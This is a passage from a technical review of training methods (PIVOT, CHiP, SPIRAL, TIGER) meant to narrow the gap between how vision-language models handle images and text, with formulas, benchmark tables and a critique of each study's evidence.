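Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, also found that the backbone mattered. They froze a third of its layers at a time during reinforcement learning. Freezing the middle or late layers removed most of the benefit, while freezing the early layers had much less effect.

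These results don't necessarily contradict Song and colleagues, who compared two trained encoders, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared an encoder with its own earlier state. Both findings would hold if reinforcement learning left the encoder about as good as before and supervised training made it slightly worse. But accuracy on the frozen-lake probe varied by about three points between checkpoints, so the probe could easily have missed a two-point improvement. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe's steady accuracy doesn't show that the encoder's vectors stayed the same. In addition, learning to play games with GRPO may affect an encoder differently from DPO on written responses.

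### A recipe for training encoders

Song and colleagues turned their finding into a recipe, Preference-Instructed Vision OpTimization (PIVOT):

1. Attach an existing encoder to a 1.5B language model.
2. Train them together on about three million visual instructions, then apply DPO with 20,000 preference pairs.
3. Detach the encoder, freeze it and connect it to a fresh language model.
4. Train the new connecting module and language model on ordinary visual instructions.

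The table gives the new model's average on the 16 visual benchmarks. The middle column replaces DPO in the second step with supervised training.

| Encoder | Original | Supervised version | PIVOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 400M parameters | 50.9% | 52.2% | 53.2% |
| SigLIP2, 400M parameters | 52.4% | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| SigLIP2, 1B parameters | 53.9% | 55.4% | 56.7% |

After 18 hours of PIVOT training on eight H100 chips, the 400M SigLIP2 encoder beat the original 1B version. But more than half of each gain came without DPO, which added only 1.0 to 1.3 points. The benefit also shrank when the researchers trained every part of the new model instead of freezing the encoder, falling from 3.2 points to 0.7 for the 400M SigLIP2 encoder. Developers who already train their encoders would therefore have less to gain.

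It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the encoder, because the PIVOT models reuse one layer of the earlier connecting module. When the researchers left that layer out, the reported average was 52.4%, the same as the original encoder's. The category scores in that row are also the original encoder's, in a different order, so the row may be a copying error. If the row is correct, the encoder alone produced no gain.

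### CHiP's four loss terms

*CHiP*, short for cross-modal hierarchical direct preference optimization, appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. It aims to reduce hallucination by telling the model more precisely what is wrong with a rejected response. The team trained LLaVA-1.6-7B and Muffin-13B on 5,000 pairs, each consisting of a faulty description and a corrected version. The loss has four terms:

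$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CHiP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{segment}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

The visual term has the same form as mDPO's conditional term but uses a noisy copy of the image instead of a crop. The response term is ordinary DPO.

The segment term is DPO with extra weight on the words that differ between the two descriptions. It replaces each response's log-probability with

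$$\frac{1}{|y|+a|y_c|}\Big(\sum_{i\in y}\log p_i + a\sum_{i\in y_c}\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $y_c$ is the set of changed tokens and $a$ is their extra weight. If 2 of a response's 20 tokens differ and $a=5$, those two tokens carry 12/30 of the weight, or 40%, instead of 10%. Dividing by the total weight stops the length of a response from affecting its score.

The token term uses $D(y)$, which adds up, over every position in a response, how far the model's predictions for the next token have moved from the reference model's:

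$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \text{sg}\big(\beta D(y_w)\big) - \beta D(y_l)$$

The "sg" means that training ignores the gradient of the first part, so this term affects the model only through the rejected response. As printed, the term rewards the model for moving away from the reference on that response. The derivation in the appendix instead puts the same expression inside DPO's $\sigma$, where it discourages such movement. The printed loss may therefore contain a sign error. The term has a weight of only 0.1.

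### Fewer hallucinations and fewer objects

CHiP had lower hallucination rates than DPO on both models. The second and fourth columns come from descriptions of photographs, and the third from answers to 96 questions.

| Model | Descriptions with an invented object, Object HalBench | Hallucination rate, MMHal-Bench | Descriptions with a hallucination, AMBER | Real objects mentioned, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
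| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 14.1% | 42.7% | 48.6% | 61.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, DPO | 11.0% | 43.8% | 38.9% | 61.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, CHiP | 4.9% | 39.6% | 24.5% | 57.8% |
| Muffin-13B | 21.5% | 60.4% | 32.1% | 48.3% |
| Muffin-13B, DPO | 13.1% | 52.1% | 26.5% | 46.9% |
| Muffin-13B, CHiP | 6.2% | 49.0% | 17.6% | 45.3% |

LLaVA's descriptions improved far more than its answers, where the fall from 42.7% to 39.6% was a difference of three questions. The descriptions improved partly because the models left things out. On Object HalBench, the share of real objects mentioned fell from 56.3% to 41.0% for Muffin and from 55.0% to 49.0% for LLaVA. The team found that the trained LLaVA tended to omit objects that were hard to make out.

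The visual term worked best in combination with the finer text terms. Adding it to plain DPO on LLaVA lowered the Object HalBench hallucination rate only from 11.0% to 9.8%, but removing it from the full method raised the rate from 4.9% to 9.2%. Removing the segment term raised the rate almost as much, to 8.6%, while removing the token term raised it to 6.1%.

### Plotting images and descriptions

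The CHiP team argues that a good model should represent an image and an accurate description of it similarly, and keep hallucinated descriptions further away. To see whether training had this effect, the researchers prepared an accurate and a hallucinated description of each of 150 photographs. They entered the photographs and descriptions into LLaVA separately and recorded the backbone's vector at the last token. To plot the vectors, they reduced them to three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most.

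The CHiP paper reports that the representations of images and accurate descriptions were closer together after CHiP than after DPO. The encoder was frozen in these runs, so any movement of the image vectors must have come from the connecting module or the backbone. Training the encoder as well brought no overall benefit. It raised CHiP's hallucination rate from 4.9% to 5.3% on Object HalBench and from 39.6% to 43.8% on MMHal-Bench, although the rate on AMBER fell.

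The plots are weak evidence, because the researchers report no distances and three dimensions may leave out much of the difference between the vectors. They also describe the DPO plot inconsistently, saying in the introduction that DPO has trouble separating accurate from hallucinated descriptions, but in the later analysis that it can tell them apart.

The choice of vector is another problem. A language model uses its last vector to predict the next token, and what should follow an image may differ from what should follow a finished description. Some of the distance may therefore reflect the model's place in the conversation rather than the content of the image.

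Even an accurate measurement of the embedding gap wouldn't show whether the model had improved at using images, because the gap can shrink, as it can in CLIP, without any image becoming easier to match with its own description. A more useful test would be whether each image became closer to its own description than to the other 149. After CHiP, accuracy on six general benchmarks changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, so the closer points in the plot did not come with a broad gain in accuracy.

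Song and colleagues scored how similarly their encoders and five separate language models represented 1,024 examples. Encoders trained with DPO scored higher than those with supervised training. But the language models never received the encoders' output, so the score doesn't show how well a backbone would use that output.

### No matched test in either study

Unlike Hua and colleagues, neither team tested its models on matched inputs, so neither study measures the modality gap.

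Song and colleagues come closest to measuring the gap with a set of text-only benchmarks, and the results show why a better encoder needn't narrow it. With a 1.5B backbone, DPO's lead over supervised training was 12.1 points on MMLU but only 1.9 points on the average of the visual benchmarks. If the same leads appeared on matched questions, the gap would be about ten points wider after DPO than after supervised training. The two models were roughly level on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, so the text advantage wasn't general. Song and colleagues suggest that the preference data happened to overlap with MMLU's subjects.

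The CHiP team had 150 photographs with accurate descriptions, which are close to matched inputs. It could have estimated the gap directly, at least for details the descriptions included, by asking the same questions about each photograph and its description before and after training.

Li and colleagues used matched inputs in their study of reinforcement learning. They gave models mathematics problems with an image, then with a written description and a black image, and counted a problem as solved only if the model solved both versions. When they took the layers that reinforcement learning had changed and copied them into models with only supervised training, this score improved.

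That score doesn't give the gap either. Let $B$ be the share of problems solved in both forms, $t$ the share solved only from text and $i$ the share solved only from the image. Then

$$\text{modality gap} = (B+t)-(B+i) = t-i$$

$B$ cancels, so a model can solve more problems in both forms while its gap stays the same or grows.

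## SPIRAL: preferring the model's own answers to the text version

*Same Semantics, Different Paths* applies DPO to matched inputs, unlike mDPO, MBPO and CHiP. Its method, SPIRAL, gives Qwen3-VL-8B the same long document as typed text and as page images, then trains the model to prefer the answer it wrote from the text. The paper reports scores for both formats, so readers can calculate how much of the gap DPO closed.

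### Why long texts become images

A language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation needed to process a document grows faster than its length. Van Sprang and colleagues found that a short question takes more tokens as an image than as text, but a densely printed page can take fewer. With SPIRAL's settings, a page of 896 by 896 pixels holds about 2,000 text tokens and becomes 784 visual tokens. Using images cut the input from 20,673 tokens to 8,145 on average, and the model processed it about twice as fast.

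*DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) drew attention to the idea by suggesting that nearly tenfold compression without loss might become possible. In *Glyph*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that *Jane Eyre* takes about 240,000 text tokens but only about 80,000 visual tokens, few enough for a model with a 128,000-token limit. But packing more text into each visual token lowers accuracy. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, their model averaged 94.7% with 1.2-fold compression, 91.2% with 2.2-fold and 72.2% with 4-fold.

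Researchers disagree about whether images are a sensible way to compress text. Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, compared DeepSeek-OCR's encoder with methods that compress the word vectors directly. Averaging neighbouring vectors preserved the text about as well at moderate compression, and a small trained network did better at every compression level. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, found that DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20% when they corrupted the text so that the model couldn't guess words from their context. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Tokens* reports three- to fivefold compression with Claude and Qwen models, but only 43% to 77% of the models' answers exactly matched the correct ones.

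SPIRAL's main test is a benchmark that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VTCBench*. The document becomes images, while the question stays typed. There are three kinds of task:

- Retrieval: the model finds a "magic number" hidden in a long text, sometimes near a similar decoy.
- Reasoning: a book excerpt mentions a vegan guest named Katie, and the model must say which character can't eat fish.
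- Memory: the model answers questions about a long conversation, such as what one speaker had been researching.

The retrieval and reasoning texts run from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The gap on such tasks can be small. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.6% from images and 89.3% from text on a version with varied fonts and spacing.

### Changing the font but not the words

Before training anything, SPIRAL changed the appearance of the pages but kept the words the same. The mild version changed the font size by one pixel and slightly altered colours and spacing. The moderate version changed the size by three pixels and swapped the font, and the severe version changed the size by five pixels and made larger changes to everything else. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on documents of up to 4,000 tokens.

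| Change | Retrieval | Reasoning | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.71 | 10.20 | 24.87 | 39.59 |
| Mild | 81.33 | 10.08 | 21.88 | 37.76 |
| Moderate | 73.26 | 11.60 | 19.75 | 34.87 |
| Severe | 60.05 | 11.06 | 18.58 | 29.90 |

The researchers conclude that the gap arises because the vision encoder responds more to the text's style than to its content, and not because rendering loses information. The test doesn't separate these explanations, because the severe version can shrink the standard 12-pixel font to 7 pixels, which makes the letters harder to read as well as different in style. When Zhao and colleagues changed one property at a time with the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shrinking the font from 12 to 7 pixels cut a memory score from 50.5 to 21.8, while changing the typeface moved it by at most 3.5 points. Legibility could therefore explain much of the drop in the table.

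The reasoning scores don't fit the researchers' explanation either. Reasoning has the largest gap on the full benchmark, at 31 points, yet its score didn't fall when the style changed. The score was already 10.20, so it had little room to fall, but something other than an unfamiliar font must be keeping it so low.

### Text answers preferred, image answers rejected

To make a preference pair, the researchers ask the model the same question twice. The answer it writes from the typed document, $y^+$, becomes the preferred response, and the answer it writes from the page images, $y^-$, becomes the rejected one. The loss then scores both answers with the images $v$ as input:

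$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(v,y^+) - s(v,y^-)\,]\big)$$

Here $s(v,y)$ is again the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The typed document is used only to produce the better answer and does not appear in the loss. Training makes that answer more likely when the model sees the pages.

Suppose the model correctly answers "Katie" when given the text, but says the book mentions no such character when given the images. With the images as input, "Katie" might start with a log-probability of −3 (a probability of 5%) and the refusal with −0.5 (61%). If training changes these log-probabilities to −1 and −2, the probability of "Katie" rises to 37% and that of the refusal falls to 14%. The input to $\sigma$ is then $0.1\times(2+1.5)=0.35$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.533.

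mDPO's image pairs penalise a model for ignoring the picture. SPIRAL's pairs penalise it for answering a complete, readable picture differently from the same text, which is much closer to the modality gap itself. But as with ordinary DPO, the model can still lower the loss without reading the pages any better. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3-VL model refused more than 60% of VTCBench's reasoning questions at every document length. If the 8B model behaves similarly, many pairs will set a name against a refusal, and the model could lower its loss by learning to always offer a name.

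The researchers removed training examples that the model answered incorrectly from text. This step requires known answers, although they describe SPIRAL as using only the model's own behaviour, with no added annotations. The synthetic questions come with answers, but a developer working with real documents might not have any. The researchers also dropped pairs with nearly identical answers or a clearly broken text answer, although skipping this second filter changed the average by only 0.2 points.

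### Correcting the model token by token

SPIRAL has a second version that uses on-policy distillation instead of preference pairs. The model first writes an answer from the page images. At each position in that answer, the researchers then compare two predictions for the next token: the one the model makes from the images, $p_{\text{img}}$, and the one it makes from the typed document, $p_{\text{text}}$. Training moves the first towards the second:

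$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \sum_k p_{\text{img}}(k\mid y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{img}}(k\mid y_{<t})}{p_{\text{text}}(k\mid y_{<t})}, \qquad y\sim p_{\text{img}}$$

The inner sum runs over every possible next token $k$. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions agree.

Suppose the hidden number is 2026 and a decoy says 2025. The model has written "202" from the images and now gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.4 and 5 a probability of 0.6. From text, the same model gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence between the two predictions is 1.14. If training moves the image prediction to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.02. DPO would only train the model to prefer one whole answer over the other, whereas distillation identifies the digit where the image and text predictions diverge.

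"On-policy" means the answers come from the model being trained, the student. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) explains that the teacher can therefore give feedback at the points the student actually reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. The same paper warns that matching a teacher's predictions doesn't control which visual evidence the student uses to reach them. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes two methods that also use text-input teachers, but for speech.

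As a baseline, SPIRAL used ordinary supervised training on the model's text answers, essentially the self-distillation that Sun and colleagues used on GSM8K and MMLU. All three methods used the same examples, but on-policy distillation generates a new answer for each one during training. The researchers judged that this would take too much compute for 100,000 examples and stopped at 30,000.

### The scores on VTCBench

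The last two rows of the table give the gap-closure share for each kind of task.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Retrieval | Reasoning | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, before training | 99.17 | 37.26 | 30.36 | 55.60 |
| Images, before training | 74.50 | 5.95 | 24.86 | 35.10 |
| Images, after DPO | 83.01 | 44.17 | 34.14 | 53.77 |
| Images, after distillation | 89.34 | 40.74 | 31.98 | 54.02 |
| Share closed by DPO | 34% | 122% | 169% | 91% |
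| Share closed by distillation | 60% | 111% | 129% | 92% |

The overall share for DPO is

$$\frac{53.77-35.10}{55.60-35.10} = \frac{18.67}{20.50} \approx 91\%$$

After DPO, retrieval is still 16 points below its original text score. Reasoning and memory exceed theirs, which offsets most of that shortfall in the average. If gains above the original text scores are excluded, DPO's share falls to 74% and distillation's to 84%.

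DPO needed more data than distillation to reach nearly the same average. Distillation scored 49.94 with 10,000 examples and 54.02 with 30,000. DPO rose from 43.29 with 10,000 examples to 50.27, then to 53.77 with 100,000. Supervised training improved only from 45.37 to 48.43 as the data grew, but it was ahead of DPO with 10,000 examples.

Training the whole model worked better than training one part. With distillation on 10,000 examples, the average for shorter documents rose from 39.59 to 45.02 when only the vision encoder was trained, to 52.24 when only the language backbone was trained, and to 55.57 when both were. DPO on 30,000 examples gave the same order (47.21, 51.21 and 57.18). The researchers trace the gap to the encoder, but training only the backbone helped more than training only the encoder in both cases. Like Sun and colleagues' similar result on GSM8K, this shows where training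 helps but doesn't identify where the gap originated.

Training also made the model less sensitive to how the page looks. Under the severe changes, the average score fell by 2.6 points after DPO, 2.7 after distillation and 5.9 after supervised training. The training pages all used one style, so this robustness didn't come from training on varied fonts. The size of the improvement is unclear because *Same Semantics, Different Paths* first gives the untrained model's drop as 9.7 points, then as 14.9 in a later comparison. The larger figure is close to the average drop for retrieval and memory alone, so the later comparison may leave out reasoning.

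The researchers repeated the training on InternVL3.5-8B, whose average rose from 13.46 to 20.33 with DPO and 22.61 with distillation. This model had no gap on GSM8K in Sun and colleagues' tests, so a model that can read one short problem in an image may still struggle with dense pages. Zhao and colleagues partly attribute its difficulty with dense pages to its design, which uses a fifth of its visual tokens for a shrunken copy of the page in which the words are illegible.

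On InternVL3.5-8B, distillation beat DPO on reasoning (13.52 against 8.48) and memory, whereas DPO did better on both with Qwen3-VL-8B. DPO's advantage may therefore be specific to Qwen3-VL-8B, or to the larger dataset used for DPO on that model. The study reports no text score for InternVL3.5-8B, so the share of the modality gap closed on that model is unknown.

### Smaller gains outside the training tasks

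The researchers also tested Qwen3-VL-8B on four benchmarks that SPIRAL didn't train on. LongBench contains various long-document tasks, including summaries and code. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with supporting documents. The last four columns use images.

| Benchmark | Text, before | Images, before | Supervised | Distillation | DPO |
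|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench | 51.78 | 34.62 | 36.50 | 37.07 | 37.98 |
| GSM8K | 94.80 | 88.70 | 89.10 | 89.60 | 90.20 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 56.17 | 40.94 | 36.31 | 47.14 | 48.16 |
| TriviaQA | 92.16 | 85.11 | 88.20 | 88.88 | 88.56 |

DPO closed about 20% of the gap on LongBench, 25% on GSM8K, 47% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 49% on TriviaQA. These gains on unfamiliar tests are far below 91%. LongBench includes questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and TriviaQA, so the four results aren't fully independent.

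Transfer seems to have been best on tasks that resembled the training. Both benchmarks with shares near 50% require a short answer from supporting documents, as SPIRAL's training questions do. LongBench's summarisation and code tasks are much less like those questions.

GSM8K is a special case because the gap was only 6.1 points, compared with 63 for the same model in Sun and colleagues' main test. The prompts probably differ. Before training, the model scored 88.70% on images in SPIRAL's test, close to the 86.96% that Sun and colleagues got by adding a request to think step by step, which suggests the model was already writing out its reasoning in SPIRAL's test. DPO's gain of 1.5 points is about 20 problems if SPIRAL used the full test set, and could be due to chance.

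Supervised training transferred worst. It closed up to about 65% of the gap on VTCBench, but only a combined 2% on the other four benchmarks, where its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Distillation closed 29% on those four and DPO 34%. Most of the difference comes from 2WikiMultihopQA, where supervised training lowered the score by 4.6 points. On the remaining three benchmarks, the combined shares are 18% for supervised training, 23% for distillation and 27% for DPO. So DPO transferred better than plain imitation of the text answers, though by less than the four-benchmark figures suggest. In a later comparison that included GRPO, Lau and colleagues found that DPO's gains on rendered problems didn't consistently carry over to ordinary visual benchmarks.

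### Learning the tasks as well as the format

SPIRAL's training data closely follows VTCBench. Of its roughly 115,000 examples, 40,000 have facts hidden in books using RULER's format, which VTCBench's retrieval task also uses. A further 21,000 use hidden facts from NoLiMa, the source of VTCBench's reasoning task, and 54,000 are invented conversations in the style of LoCoMo, the source of VTCBench's memory task. The researchers used none of the test's hidden words in training, so the model couldn't memorise answers, but it could learn what kind of question to expect and how to reply.

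The reasoning scores show that DPO taught the model more than how to treat images like text. After DPO, the model scored 44.17 on reasoning from page images, higher than the 37.26 it had originally scored from typed documents. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the original model scored 7.18 from text and 0.94 from images. DPO raised the image score to 22.26, about three times the original text score, even though none of the reasoning examples in the training data was longer than 4,000 tokens.

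A student can overtake its teacher here because the researchers had removed the teacher's wrong answers. The original text score also left a lot of room for improvement. In Zhao and colleagues' results, Qwen3-8B, a text-only model of the same size, averages 57.5 on the typed reasoning questions, 20 points above Qwen3-VL-8B. If Qwen3-VL-8B often refuses these questions in text too, training it to answer would raise its score in both formats. Memory scores could rise simply because the model learns to reply in the expected short phrases, since they measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer.

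Task learning also favours SPIRAL in comparisons with other models. Its 8B model reportedly beat models up to 30 times larger, but those models had no training on these kinds of question.

*Same Semantics, Different Paths* reports text scores only for the original model, and text accuracy after training is the most important missing result. Without it, the gap after training is unknown, because the 91% share compares new image scores with an old text score. In Sun and colleagues' tests, training on images changed text accuracy on MMLU by between -6 and +15 points. If SPIRAL's text average had risen by 15 points, the gap after DPO would be 16.8 points, not much less than the original 20.5. If it had fallen by 6, the model would score 4 points higher on images than on text.

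The study comes close to answering this with another measurement, the difference between the probabilities the model gives to answers from text and from images. This difference shrank much more after DPO than after supervised training. But the study reports only the difference, which would also shrink if the model became less certain when it read text.

Testing the trained models on the typed VTCBench documents would give the missing score. A plain-text control like TokenSwap's would separate the effect of learning the task from the effect of the page images.

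## TIGER: supervised, preference and reinforcement training compared

In their study of TIGER, Lau and colleagues train four models on images of mathematics problems using supervised learning, DPO or GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which SPIRAL's comparison of training methods left out. All three methods use the same problems, so this is the most direct comparison of preference optimisation with its alternatives on matched inputs.

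### Splitting the gap in two

Before training anything, the researchers measured how much of the gap comes from misreading. They drew the MATH-500 problems as images and tested each model on the typed problem ($T$), on the image ($I$), and on the model's own transcription of the image, entered as a new typed problem ($E$). The gap then splits into two parts:

$$T - I = \underbrace{(T - E)}_{\text{reading}} + \underbrace{(E - I)}_{\text{reasoning access}}$$

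| Model | Text | Own transcription | Image | Reading part | Reasoning-access part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% | −0.9 | 5.5 |

The models lost almost nothing when they worked from their own transcriptions, so nearly the whole gap falls in the second part. Lau and colleagues call this part the reasoning-access gap, because they think the models read the problem correctly but fail to connect it with the reasoning they can do on text.

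The subtraction doesn't fully support that name, because the second part includes every error that writing out the problem fixes. A model has to process every word to transcribe a picture, so it could correctly copy a number that it would misread when solving the problem directly.

Some of the paper's sample responses do show a model reading the problem correctly and then making a mistake. Asked how many pairs of integers satisfy $|a+bi|\le 5$, Qwen3-VL-8B derived the right inequality from the image, then miscounted the pairs and answered 63 instead of 81. Other samples are barely reasoning failures. Asked what power of 4 equals 8, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly found 3/2 but gave its final answer as $4^{3/2}$.

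The paper also reports that 92.36% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on the images (133 of 144) came with a correct transcription. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model transcribed 96.8% of all the problems correctly, which almost guaranteed a high percentage. The model also gets about 122 of the 500 problems wrong when they are given as text, so most of the 144 errors have nothing to do with the gap.

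Of the 16 problems that the model transcribed incorrectly, it answered 11 wrongly (69%), compared with 27% of the rest. At the lower rate, it would have made about 7 fewer errors, roughly a third of the 22-error gap between images and text. This probably overestimates the harm from misreading, because long or complicated problems are harder both to copy and to solve. The model's score on its own transcriptions is better evidence that reading matters little here.

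The gap persisted at every sampling temperature the researchers tried, but its size depended on how the text was rendered. White text on a black square widened Qwen3-VL-8B's gap from 4.7 to 13.1 points, though the model still scored 74.0% when given its own transcriptions of those images.

### Choosing the training problems

To build its training set, TIGER starts with about 45,000 typed mathematics problems with known answers and has each model attempt every problem once as text and once as an image. It keeps only the problems that the model gets right as text and wrong as an image. If a model answered the baker's question with 18 when it was typed and 42 when it was a picture, the question would enter the set along with both responses.

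This left 1,586 problems for InternVL3.5-1B and between 3,401 and 4,043 for each Qwen model. The three methods use them differently, but always with the image as input:

- Supervised training teaches the model to produce its correct text response.
- DPO trains it to prefer that response to its own wrong response from the image, a stricter version of SPIRAL's pairs.
- GRPO samples eight new responses to the image and rewards each for a correct answer (0.9) and the required format (0.1). It uses the text version only to select the problem.

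Problems are selected from one attempt in each format, so the set also includes problems that the model solves inconsistently in both. These suit GRPO particularly well, since it learns from groups that mix right and wrong answers. When the researchers trained InternVL3.5-1B on random problems instead, its average over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 points, compared with 5.1 for the selected set. Selection helps, but part of the advantage may come from choosing problems of the right difficulty. Training on a set chosen for mixed results on images, whatever the text result, would test this.

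### Results on four models

The table shows image accuracy on six benchmarks, with accuracy on typed versions, where they exist, in brackets. BBH is a varied set of hard reasoning tasks, MathVision contains mathematics questions with pictures, and EMMA covers chemistry, coding, mathematics and physics. "GRPO, typed" is a control that uses the same problems in text form.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 images | BBH images | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | EMMA | Average |
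|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | None | 37.3 (45.1) | 31.6 (38.2) | 48.6 | 25.0 | 15.8 | 8.1 | 27.7 |
| | Supervised | 43.9 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 28.9 |
| | DPO | 38.0 | 29.9 | 49.7 | 26.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 28.5 |
| | GRPO, typed | 40.2 | 33.5 | 50.3 | 24.8 | 17.3 | 8.5 | 29.1 |
| | GRPO, images | 49.9 | 37.8 | 51.2 | 27.9 | 21.2 | 8.9 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 39.9 (50.9) | 37.7 (47.3) | 61.8 | 33.9 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 35.8 |
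| | Supervised | 52.8 | 46.5 | 63.0 | 37.1 | 24.6 | 20.8 | 40.8 |
| | DPO | 54.0 | 47.7 | 63.1 | 34.8 | 22.4 | 21.3 | 40.6 |
| | GRPO, typed | 45.9 | 43.8 | 63.5 | 37.0 | 25.2 | 21.3 | 39.5 |
| | GRPO, images | 58.8 | 49.5 | 64.1 | 38.8 | 25.8 | 21.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 58.3 (63.8) | 47.1 (57.5) | 68.9 | 43.9 | 25.1 | 22.2 | 44.3 |
| | Supervised | 59.6 | 46.6 | 69.1 | 45.7 | 26.8 | 22.9 | 45.1 |
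| | DPO | 62.0 | 48.6 | 70.4 | 44.6 | 26.7 | 23.0 | 45.9 |
| | GRPO, typed | 58.5 | 56.2 | 68.5 | 46.3 | 27.7 | 24.5 | 47.0 |
| | GRPO, images | 64.8 | 56.8 | 70.6 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 25.7 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 70.9 (75.5) | 77.1 (78.5) | 75.7 | 54.5 | 51.2 | 30.6 | 60.0 |
| | Supervised | 77.1 | 75.8 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 48.5 | 24.1 | 60.4 |
| | DPO | 76.9 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 58.0 | 50.2 | 27.8 | 60.8 |
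| | GRPO, typed | 79.3 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 57.5 | 51.8 | 34.8 | 62.9 |
| | GRPO, images | 82.4 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 65.8 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 66.3 |

GRPO on images scored highest in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. DPO and supervised training were about equal, and each had the higher average score on two of the four models.

DPO's effect varied widely between models. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 39.9% to 54.0% on rendered MATH-500, above the 50.9% the model originally scored on text, but raised InternVL3.5-1B by less than a point. On Qwen3-VL-8B it raised rendered MATH-500 by 6.0 points but lowered rendered BBH, MathVision and EMMA by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.8 points. Supervised training also lowered these three scores, and lowered MathVision and EMMA more than DPO did, so the harm isn't specific to DPO. It may come from training on a fixed set of worked mathematics answers.

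The source of the training answers also mattered, more for supervised training than for DPO. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 26.8% on MathVision after supervised training on its own text responses, but 19.2% after training on solutions from the original dataset. With DPO, switching to the dataset solutions lowered accuracy only from 26.7% to 25.0%.

The methods use the same problems but different amounts of training. With a batch size of 128, one pass over Qwen3-VL-8B's 3,401 pairs gives DPO about 27 updates. GRPO makes 15 passes with eight responses per problem, or about 408,000 responses. To check whether DPO and supervised training had stopped too early, the researchers ran both for 15 passes on the two Qwen2.5 models, and neither improved. But these extra passes reused the same responses, while GRPO generates new ones as it trains. Testing a version of DPO that formed new pairs from the model's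 latest responses would show whether GRPO's advantage comes from its objective or from its fresh data.

GRPO also raised the models' average scores on four broader benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.3 points. These cover charts, college-level questions, general image understanding and spatial relations in homes. Lau and colleagues didn't test DPO or supervised training on these benchmarks.

### What typed problems can teach

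GRPO on images could improve a model's general reasoning, its use of images, or both. The control with typed problems helps separate these effects. The next table shows the gains in points, averaged over the four models.

| Training | MATH-500 images | BBH images | Four visual benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| DPO | 6.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| GRPO, typed | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
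| GRPO, images | 12.4 | 7.4 | 3.8 |

GRPO trained on typed problems, without any images, produced almost half the gain on ordinary visual benchmarks that GRPO produced with images. This was about twice the gain from DPO trained on images. A developer who wants better visual scores may therefore gain more from reinforcement learning on text than from preference pairs designed to close the modality gap.

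Lau and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to training on images, but images may have contributed less than this because the selection rule weakened the control. The models had already solved every one of these problems from text, so many groups of eight typed attempts would have been entirely correct, which gives GRPO no signal about correctness. The same problems shown as images were more likely to produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. A fairer control would use typed problems that the model solves only some of the time.

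Training on typed problems raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on rendered BBH by 9.1 points, and training on images raised it by 9.7, so using images added almost nothing. On rendered MATH-500, the gains were 0.2 points from typed problems and 6.5 from images. Images seem to have mattered most on problems similar to those in the training set.

*Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* also reports that reinforcement learning outperforms supervised training on tests that combine skills the model learned separately. Transfer between text and images remained weak in that study, which fits the limited benefit from typed problems here.

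Better reading doesn't explain GRPO's gains. Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly both before and after training, but of the problems it transcribed correctly, it solved 351 before training and 407 after. The other three models' transcriptions also hardly changed.

### The missing text scores

*TIGER*, an earlier version of the paper, states in its abstract that the method "consistently narrows the modality gap". The evidence is incomplete because neither the main results nor the appendices give any model's accuracy on typed MATH-500 or BBH after TIGER training.

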